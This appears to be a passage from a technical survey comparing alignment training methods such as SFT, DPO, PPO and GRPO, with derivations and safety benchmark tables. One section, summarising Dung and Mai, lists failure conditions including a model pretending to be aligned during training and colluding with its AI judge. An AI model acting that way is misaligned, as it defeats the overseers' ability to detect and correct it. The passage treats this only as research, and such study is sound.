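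Some of the methods include others. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives ORPO's contrast term a weight λ. Setting λ to zero leaves plain SFT, so comparing ORPO with SFT on the same preferred answers shows what the contrast term adds. DPO usually includes SFT too, because developers run it on an SFT checkpoint. If the preference pairs come from some other model, DPO's inventors recommend SFT on the preferred answers first, to create a suitable reference model.

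The methods differ in what they keep the model close to, which the row on closeness doesn't show. According to *Agent Q* (2024), the only restraint in SFT on a model's own filtered answers is the limit on the number of training rounds. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) says that training without negative examples also keeps a model near the source of its data. This resembles a KL penalty when the source is the model itself, but when people wrote the answers, SFT pulls the model towards their answers and possibly away from the reference model.

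### Deriving DPO from RLHF

RLHF and DPO look further apart in the table than they are mathematically. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward over β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

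$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, call the objective for a single request $J(\pi)$ and substitute this definition into it, which gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the model equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

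Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. With $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, what remains is

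$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and adjusts that model to make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. This training objective is the DPO loss.

Suppose the reference model has three possible answers to the request for a message that tricks a grandmother. It writes the scam message with probability 0.6, refuses bluntly with probability 0.3, and refuses with an offer of legitimate help with probability 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the optimal probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving β doubles the exponents and moves the optimal probabilities to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

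| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam message | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Blunt refusal | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Refusal with offer of help | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 1.24 |

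DPO can recover the rewards from these probabilities. At β = 1, the log of the ratio of the optimum's probability to the reference probability is 1.23 for the refusal with an offer and −0.77 for the scam message. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between their rewards, and σ(2) gives the same 88% chance that a rater prefers the refusal.

The example also shows how much the optimum depends on the starting model. At β = 1 the blunt refusal remains the most probable answer because it started out three times as probable as the other refusal, which raters prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimum as the reference policy tilted by the exponentiated reward. Tilting multiplies each answer's probability, so an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero. A safe answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage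 of about 13.8β to become as probable as an answer that the reference model gives nearly every time.

### SFT on the best of several samples

SFT itself uses no rewards, but it can move a model in much the same direction if the developer draws *N* answers to each prompt from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest reward, and runs SFT on the answers kept. *BOND* (2024) calls this distilling best-of-N sampling into the model, which then needs only one sample per request.

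The last two columns of the table give the targets of such training. The scam message is selected only if all *N* draws produce it, which has probability $0.6^N$. The refusal with an offer is selected whenever at least one draw produces it, which has probability $1-0.9^N$. Best-of-4 gives this refusal the same share as the RLHF optimum at β = 1, and best-of-10 comes close to the optimum at β = 0.5. Best-of-N removes the scam message faster than RLHF, but it earns slightly less reward for the same KL divergence from the reference model. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the RLHF optimum would have an average reward of 1.26 instead of 1.21.

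*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives 0.64 for four samples and 1.40 for ten. The values in the example are lower because several draws can tie for the best score.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N and the RLHF optimum become equivalent as answers grow longer. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the earlier ones, which real language models don't do, and that the reward adds up token by token. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version of best-of-N that favours high rewards without always taking the top answer. Its KL divergence from the RLHF optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers sampled.

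*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this training can't go beyond best-of-N sampling from the starting model. Repeated rounds can go further, since two rounds of best-of-2 give exactly the same probabilities as best-of-4 if the model learns its targets perfectly.

SFT on other people's answers is more loosely connected to reinforcement learning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward when the reward is 1 for reproducing the example answer and 0 for anything else. The proof replaces *u*, the model's probability for an answer divided by the data source's, with 1 + log *u*, which is never larger. The two are equal only at *u* = 1, so the bound gets looser as the model's probabilities move away from the source's.

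### Results that unify more methods

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, repeated the DPO derivation with a general prior in place of the reference model. Different priors produce different published methods. Using the reference model as the prior gives DPO, adding a penalty for long answers gives R-DPO, and using the model from the previous training round gives DICE. SimPO has no reference model and fits only if the prior contains the model being trained. The derivation assumes a fixed prior, so in cases like SimPO the loss matches the formula but the proof about its optimum doesn't apply.

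Another group of results treats alignment as separating two sets of answers. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF and its variants estimate a divergence, a statistical distance, between safe or preferred answers and harmful or less preferred ones. KTO corresponds to total variation, a standard distance, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) lists two other methods that correspond to other distances. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme to on-policy reinforcement learning by treating answers with above-average rewards as the good set. The data determine which answers count as good or bad, and the loss function determines which distance between them the training estimates.

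*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the broadest equivalence. Every language model corresponds to a reward model that scores an answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. If RLHF is limited to reward models of this kind and optimisation is perfect, RLHF and direct training on the preference pairs have the same optima, regardless of how many pairs there are or what they cover. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy.

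They also compared SFT with a version of SPIN, a method that treats the example answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. In expectation, this version's updates are identical to those of SFT, even though it appears to add contrast and on-policy data. The updates match because pushing down all of a model's own samples equally has no average effect on their probabilities. An ingredient can therefore be present in a method and contribute nothing, and the ingredient table doesn't show when this happens.

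Similar derivations exist for safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, add the constraint that unsafe answers must have zero probability. The optimum keeps its form, but each unsafe answer gets a reward of minus infinity. In the example at β = 1, the scam message disappears and the two refusals get 0.52 and 0.48. The developer can pursue this optimum by editing the preference pairs:

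- Keep the pair if the preferred answer is safe.
- Swap the two answers if only the rejected one is safe.
- Drop the pair if both are unsafe.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs then has the right optimum, so SafeDPO differs from ordinary DPO almost entirely in its data. An optional margin strengthens the push away from unsafe answers without changing the optimum. The proof assumes that the reference model already assigns at least some minimum probability to safe answers on every request.

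Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, which includes SafeDPO as a special case, use a finite penalty *C* for unsafe answers. With *s* = 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\times\left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l)}{P(y_l\succ y_w)}\right)^{1/\beta}\times e^{-C(s_w-s_l)/\beta}$$

The three factors come from the reference model, the preference data and the safety labels. For the refusal with an offer against the scam message, at β = 1 and *C* = 3, the factors are 1/6, 7.4 and 20.1, so the optimum favours the refusal by about 25 to 1. The logarithms of the factors add, with −1.8 from the reference model, 2 from the preferences and 3 from the safety labels. This divides the safety result exactly into components, but only for the optimum of the training objective.

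### Why equal optima can give different models

Developers train on a limited set of pairs and stop before reaching any optimum. The pairs may also leave out answers that the model would give. For instance, the example could include a fourth answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries and that appears in no pair. A model could give this answer 90% of the time and split the other 10% among the original three in the same proportions as before. The DPO loss wouldn't change, because it depends only on the answers in the pairs. In RLHF, the model would produce the fourth answer during training, and its KL divergence from the reference model would rise from 0.30 to about 5.9. RLHF therefore has a protection that DPO lacks, although both use a reference model.

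DPO can also overfit when labels are scarce. If a pair appears only once, its observed preference rate is 100% rather than the true 88%, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this growth often left even preferred answers with almost no probability. A reward model fitted to the same labels can overfit too, but the developer can stop fitting it early and still apply the full KL penalty afterwards. In DPO, the same stopping point determines both how closely the model fits the labels and how far it moves from the original model.

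They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum favours the answers that raters prefer. The example at β = 1 breaks this condition. Raters prefer the refusal with an offer to the blunt refusal 73% of the time, yet the optimum gives the refusal with an offer a probability of 0.34 and the blunt refusal 0.38. With unlimited data, DPO would still arrive at those figures, because it would fit the 73%, so the objection does not refute the original derivation. The objection matters when the proof's assumption that labels are certain is close to the truth, as it is when each pair has only one label. DPO's loss can then fall while the model still favours the rejected answer, because DPO rewards any improvement over the reference model.

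RLHF's reward model introduces a weakness of its own. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies two approximations in RLHF, which are turning comparisons into scores and relying on a reward model to score answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes the second but keeps the first. If a reward model wrongly gives high scores to refusals that lecture the user, PPO can generate such refusals during training and make them common, whereas DPO trains on a fixed dataset that may not contain any.

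Swamy and colleagues tested their theorem by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both arms used the DPO loss, the same starting checkpoint and the same number of updates. The offline arm trained on the original preference pairs. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per post, scored them with a reward model fitted to the original pairs, and trained on the best and worst. The online arm did better, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice.

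They suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network learns a good reward model more easily than a good policy from the same pairs. Reinforcement learning would then need to search only among policies that suit a simple reward model. Two results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones of equal size, and reward models built from token probabilities, as in the theorem, predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary ones. Nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier.

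If this explanation is right, the advantage may be small for plain refusals, because a stock refusal is about as easy to write as to recognise. It should be larger for requests where a safe answer must also be useful. The experiment used summaries, so it didn't test either prediction.

### How far the comparison with therapy holds

A developer can copy a checkpoint and fine-tune each copy with a different method, so every method starts from the same model. Psychotherapists can't do this with a patient, because the first treatment changes the patient. Using identical copies also avoids the differences between patients that require therapy trials to recruit hundreds of people per arm. The developer can apply the methods in any order, without effects left over from an earlier experiment.

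Testing one checkpoint on ten thousand prompts measures that checkpoint very precisely but gives little evidence of how other models would respond to the same training. Even two runs of the same method can differ, because training has random elements such as the order of the examples. Swamy and colleagues repeated their runs with three random seeds. A convincing study would also need several base models.

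Nothing in SFT or DPO clearly corresponds to the common factors that therapists discuss most, such as a patient's expectation of getting better or the bond with a therapist. The nearest equivalents are the effects of any further training, such as teaching the model the chat format or making its answers shorter. Sham training, a control run with the same amount of training but without the supposed safety ingredient, could measure these effects.

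Researcher allegiance has a more direct parallel in fine-tuning. Researchers can try dozens of settings for their own method and run its rivals on the defaults, just as therapy researchers can give rival therapists less training. Swamy and colleagues guarded against this by spending much of their effort on tuning offline DPO, the method that should lose if their preferred explanation was right. Offline DPO scored higher than in earlier publications but still lost.

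Equal results between therapies were puzzling because the therapies rest on conflicting theories. But theory predicts equal results for RLHF and DPO under ideal conditions, so a difference between them would need explaining. A tie is therefore weaker evidence for any particular common factor, such as their safety prompts, than it might seem, because two methods with the same objective could tie for other reasons.

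### Failure modes the methods share

Methods that share ingredients may also fail in the same situations. This would weaken defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections so that one works when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the protections add nothing.

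Partial correlation is nearly as bad. Suppose half of each protection's failures come from one shared cause and the rest are independent. That cause alone would defeat all ten protections 5% of the time, and adding an eleventh would hardly change that.

Dung and Mai judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF was vulnerable to five:

- AI capabilities grow very high or jump suddenly.
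- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the second stage of constitutional training, was vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between the model and its AI judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor provides the training signal for a stronger model, was vulnerable to the same six. None of the three techniques was vulnerable to the remaining condition, a safety method too costly for developers to adopt. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the techniques' shared pipeline of pretraining, SFT and RLHF. The common factors in the ingredient table could explain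 shared failures as well as shared safety gains.

This weakens the case for counting RLHF and constitutional training as separate layers of protection, at least against those five conditions. Constitutional training might still fix ordinary errors that RLHF left behind, such as answering a disguised request that the human raters never saw.

The analysis consists of reasoned judgments, not measurements. Each entry is a yes, a no or a question mark, so two techniques can be listed as sharing a failure mode even if one is far less likely to fail from it. The paper's table and text also disagree on some entries for two more speculative techniques, though not for the three above. To replace some of the judgments with measurements, researchers could train copies of one checkpoint, each with a different method, then attack them and count how often the same prompt defeats several copies.

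Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations directly and doesn't depend on anyone judging answers. In their assessment, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation from training, to which six of the seven techniques are vulnerable.

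## Do the methods differ when data and tuning are matched?

Early comparisons covered only two or three methods at a time. Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF. According to Janiak and colleagues' summary, RLHF coped better with unfamiliar prompts but gave less varied answers. In 2024 Xu and colleagues (a different group from the Apertus developers) compared DPO with PPO, and Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data, training procedure and loss function. By then DPO had many variants, whose inventors often claimed small improvements over it. Each inventor used different data, starting models and settings, so it was hard to tell what had caused the improvement.

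### Eight preference methods with the same tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained DPO and seven related methods from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, then compared the best results. ORPO and a similar method called ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β, so the researchers gave them a separate SFT stage and added a β.

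Most of ORPO's apparent disadvantage came from its training pipeline. In its original form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers when a 3B model summarised Reddit posts and when an 8B model answered the difficult user requests in ArenaHard.

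| Method | Ranking | Score based on | Reddit summaries | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | None | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | Reference model | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Reference model | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Probability alone | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Reference model | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Reference model | 91.8 | 15.1 |
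| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Reference model | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other. On ArenaHard, the four pairwise methods all beat the four pointwise ones, by 4.9 points on average. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this split gives the largest gap, which would happen by luck 1 time in 70. Each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so neighbouring methods are harder to separate, and DPO's lead over APO-Zero could be noise. Scoring answers by odds rather than against a reference model made no consistent difference.

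A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, $s_w$ and $s_l$. A pointwise loss pushes each score towards its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}=-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

Suppose a model scores the preferred answer 3 and the rejected answer 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, the ranking and the pairwise loss don't change, but the pointwise loss drops to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards changes that don't improve the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder examples. If so, the gap between the methods should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little for either loss on very hard ones.

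The shared part of the gain is large. On ArenaHard, ASFT, the weakest of the eight methods, gained 10.9 points over the SFT checkpoint, or 58% of the 18.9 points gained by SimPO, the strongest. On Reddit summaries, every method achieved at least 91% of the best result. This shared gain combines the effects of the preference pairs, the contrast between answers and a second round of training, so it doesn't show which of these factors matters.

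None of these experiments measured safety. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested instruction following, summarization and mathematics. They used only fixed preference pairs, so the comparison didn't include PPO. The ranking of methods may also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which compared algorithms including 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, found that the ranking changed between 3B and 7B models.

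### Familiar and unfamiliar harmful prompts

Janiak and colleagues measured safety, though on the old LLaMA-7B. They trained separate versions with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, all from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same mixture of general instructions and safety data. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each version answered at a low sampling temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable answers. The first test set comes from the same source as the safety training data. For Best-of-16, the SFT model generates 16 answers without further training, and PPO's reward model picks the best one.

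| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

Only the four preference methods are comparable, because the SFT model had seen no safety examples. Their scores are within 5.5 points of each other on familiar prompts but spread across almost 50 points on DataAdvisor. A researcher who tested only familiar prompts could reasonably have concluded that the methods were similar.

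DPO and PPO remain close even on unfamiliar prompts. PPO's small lead on DataAdvisor nearly disappears at a higher temperature, where the rates are 2.0% and 2.4%. On BeaverTails, DPO is safer at both temperatures, by 5 to 7 points. The results therefore don't show that either method is safer in general, which fits the mathematical link between them.

ORPO's poor results may have more to do with how Janiak and colleagues ran it. They started it from an SFT checkpoint and kept the SFT term in its loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tried that combination, ORPO scored 13.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.1% without the SFT term. Janiak and colleagues suspect the SFT term themselves, but they also used a learning rate eight times the highest one that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for this setup. They report tuning only PPO's KL penalty, so KTO might also have done better with other settings.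 KTO, which learns from single answers, was safer than pairwise ORPO on all three sets, so the split between pairwise and pointwise losses doesn't explain the results.

Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but hardly improved on the SFT model. Best-of-N sampling and RLHF should move a model in much the same direction, but not necessarily equally far. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 from the SFT model, whereas Janiak and colleagues let PPO reach almost 6. PPO's extra safety may come from that greater distance, so a fair comparison of methods would have to match their KL divergence from the SFT model.

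None of the trained models refused more than 2.2% of ordinary harmless requests at the low temperature, so they did not become safer by refusing everything. But ordinary requests are an easy test of over-refusal, and harmless prompts that look dangerous might have revealed larger differences between the methods.

### Giving SFT the safety data too

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide the best evidence on whether SFT would have done as well as the preference methods if it had seen the same safety examples. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two such models on the prompts of STAR-1, a small safety dataset. One copy of each model learned by SFT from STAR-1's written answers, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward model. They also compared SFT with CPO, a preference method, on a second dataset, R2D-R1. The scores run from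 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

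Reinforcement learning beat SFT in every comparison, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. On the DeepSeek model, SFT achieved 95% of reinforcement learning's gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. On Qwen3 it achieved a little over 60% on both, although those gains were small. The choice of SFT dataset mattered far more, with differences of 0.22 to 0.39 between the best and the worst. Training length may explain part of that gap, because the researchers ran five passes over STAR-1 and only one over each of the larger datasets.

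Even the small lead for reinforcement learning isn't clearly due to the algorithm. Both arms used the same prompts, but the reinforcement learning arm also used a reward model trained on a large body of other preference data. Reinforcement learning was also the method Jia and colleagues were proposing. AIR-Bench counts refusals, and their main results don't measure over-refusal, so some of the lead on that test could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

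The gain from SFT also depended on whether the examples suited the model. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and SFT on them raised the related DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39. The same training raised the score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but finished behind the DeepSeek model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found much larger differences, in both directions. Their SFT method, ThinkSafe, trains a reasoning model on safe answers it generated itself. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, is a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. In the table below, the columns for harmful answers show averages across three benchmarks, and false refusals are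 refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | After SFT | After GRPO | False refusals: after SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 5.8% | 33.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 5.6% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.9% | 39.2% | 30.8% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 52.0% | 24.9% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 25.6% |

SFT was far better on the Qwen3 models. GRPO gave fewer harmful answers on the DeepSeek models, though on the 8B version it also refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

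GRPO has a weakness that may account for part of this. If all the answers in a group are unsafe, they all get the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing about how to be safer. When a model answers a prompt safely with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

With eight answers per group, a model that answers a prompt safely half the time produces a group with both safe and unsafe answers 99% of the time, but a model that is safe 5% of the time produces such a group only 34% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that half the groups in a trial run were entirely unsafe. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it trains the model on a safe answer regardless of what the model would have written.

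GRPO struggled least with the least safe models, although the formula seems to predict the opposite. But the formula applies to each prompt separately, not to a model's average failure rate. A model that always fails on 30% of prompts and never on the rest produces no mixed groups, while one that fails 58% of the time on every prompt produces them almost always. The pattern in the table would make sense if the Qwen3 models were more consistent on each prompt.

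Chen and colleagues' result for SFT followed by GRPO on Qwen3-8B is also odd. On their combined measure of harmful answers and false refusals, it had an error of 12.5%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe alone. Either GRPO undid most of what SFT had achieved, or the SFT stage in that run was weaker than ThinkSafe. DPO had an error of 17.9% and GRPO alone 15.5%. All these methods were baselines for a new method that Chen and colleagues were introducing, so they had little reason to optimize them.

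Methods that perform equally well on harmful prompts can also differ on harmless ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an experiment in Hausa in which a model refused every harmful test prompt both after SFT and after a further stage of DPO. The attack success rate was the same at both stages, but false refusals fell from 40.5% to 11.0% after DPO. The DPO model had also had more training, so we can't be confident that the loss function caused the drop.

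### How far tuning alone can move the result

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ran the widest search over settings in a safety task. They started from one 7B model, trained a reward model on safety preferences, and used it for PPO and GRPO. For DPO, they trained directly on the same preferences. The table shows how much each method raised the average reward within a fixed limit on KL divergence. The best possible gain under that limit was 2.76.

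| Method | Settings tried | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13 | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| PPO | 13 | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| DPO | 18 | 0.51 | 1.69 |

PPO's best result beat DPO's best by 0.39, but changing the settings shifted each method's result by almost 1.2. With β at 0.01, raising DPO's learning rate tenfold cut its gain from 1.69 to 0.52. A researcher could make either method win by tuning it and leaving the other on a poor setting. Five repeats of PPO with different seeds gave almost the same curve, so random variation mattered much less than the settings.

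GRPO is the exception, because its worst setting still beat DPO's best. The difference looks real, but the metric favours GRPO and PPO because it is the score from the reward model they were trained with, which DPO never used. A model can also learn to score higher on a reward model without becoming safer. DPO's best run used the lowest β and learning rate in the search, so a better setting may lie just outside that range.

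PPO and GRPO rank differently depending on the measure. GRPO reached a slightly higher peak reward, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO had a larger area under the curve of reward against KL divergence, about 5.0 compared with 4.1 for GRPO. PPO gave more reward for small departures from the original model, so the better method depends on how far a developer is willing to let the model move.

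### Keeping safety during harmless training

Developers often fine-tune an already safety-trained model on a new task, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training objective affects how much of its safety the model keeps. This is a different question from which method makes a model safe in the first place.

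One study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and four other models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives. Four were SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, DPO and ORPO. The fifth, conditional fine-tuning, puts a control token such as "safe" before each prompt. The sixth, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model connects the behaviour with being asked for it. The study then tested each model with five simple jailbreaks.

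Vennemeyer and colleagues report that attack success rates were similar across training objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. The rates diverged from 200,000 tokens onwards, when models trained with SFT and DPO became more vulnerable and those trained with ORPO were the least vulnerable. They conclude that the choice of objective has little effect in short training but a large effect in long training.

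Their averaged results support this less well than their curves do. On three of the four datasets, the six averages are within 1.6 points of each other and all the 95% intervals overlap. The methods separate clearly only on mathematics. ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on that dataset at 6.8%, but plain SFT was second at 8.5%, and its interval overlaps ORPO's. SFT with a KL penalty was the worst at 11.5%, although Vennemeyer and colleagues count that penalty among the protective objectives. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so this result is weak evidence about strong regularisation. Averaging over short and long training could shrink a difference that appears late, but it couldn't reverse one if the objectives had started out alike.

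ORPO's advantage may also come from its data. Vennemeyer and colleagues put unsafe answers among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, which gave those two methods information about safety that SFT never received. The data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO had the same information and did no better than SFT. In their formulas, ORPO's loss is the SFT loss plus a small multiple of the DPO loss, so comparing the three methods comes close to testing the two parts separately and together. On mathematics, the combination resisted attacks better than either part alone.

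A model may forget less simply because it has learned less. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the maths problems, while the inoculation prompting model had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. All six objectives used the same learning rate, but that does not mean they were equally well tuned. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best learning rate for ORPO was twenty times higher when it started from the base model than when it followed SFT.

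### Equivalent in general, or only on easy tests?

These results could mean that the methods are equivalent once researchers match the data and tune each method properly, or that they only look equivalent on easy tests and after short training.

There is good evidence that easy tests make different methods look equally effective. Seven methods tied on Reddit summaries and four scored nearly the same on familiar harmful prompts, but the same methods differed on harder material. Too little training data can hide differences in the same way. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with three methods that work on a model's internal activations. With 500 preference pairs, all four had attack success rates between 33% and 35%. With 5,000 pairs, DPO's rate fell to 25%, while the others stayed at about 35%. Using 1,000 high-quality pairs lowered DPO's rate by a similar amount, to 24%.

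It is less clear that the gaps on hard tests come from the methods themselves. Gorbatovski and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tuned every method over a wide range, but neither group tested the resulting models on unfamiliar harmful prompts with an independent judge. Janiak and colleagues used such prompts and found the biggest gaps, but they tuned only PPO and used a form of ORPO that does badly elsewhere. A 50-point gap is too large to dismiss, but the range of results for PPO and DPO shows that tuning can make a large difference.

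The answer also depends on which methods one compares. DPO and PPO performed similarly on unfamiliar prompts despite unequal tuning, which is the best evidence here for equivalence on a hard test. In matched comparisons between SFT on good safety examples and reinforcement learning, the results range from a 27-point lead for SFT, through a near tie, to a 12-point lead for GRPO, depending on the base model, so no single ranking fits them. They suggest that SFT does well when its examples suit the model, and that reinforcement learning does well when the model already produces some safe answers to reward.

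## Do the methods change the same things inside the model?

Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and PPO versions of the same model resisted unfamiliar harmful prompts about equally well. The two versions could still refuse in different ways, so researchers have begun to compare what different methods change inside a model. If SFT, DPO and the others all changed the same few components, a common factor would be more likely to explain their shared gain.

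### Tools for looking inside

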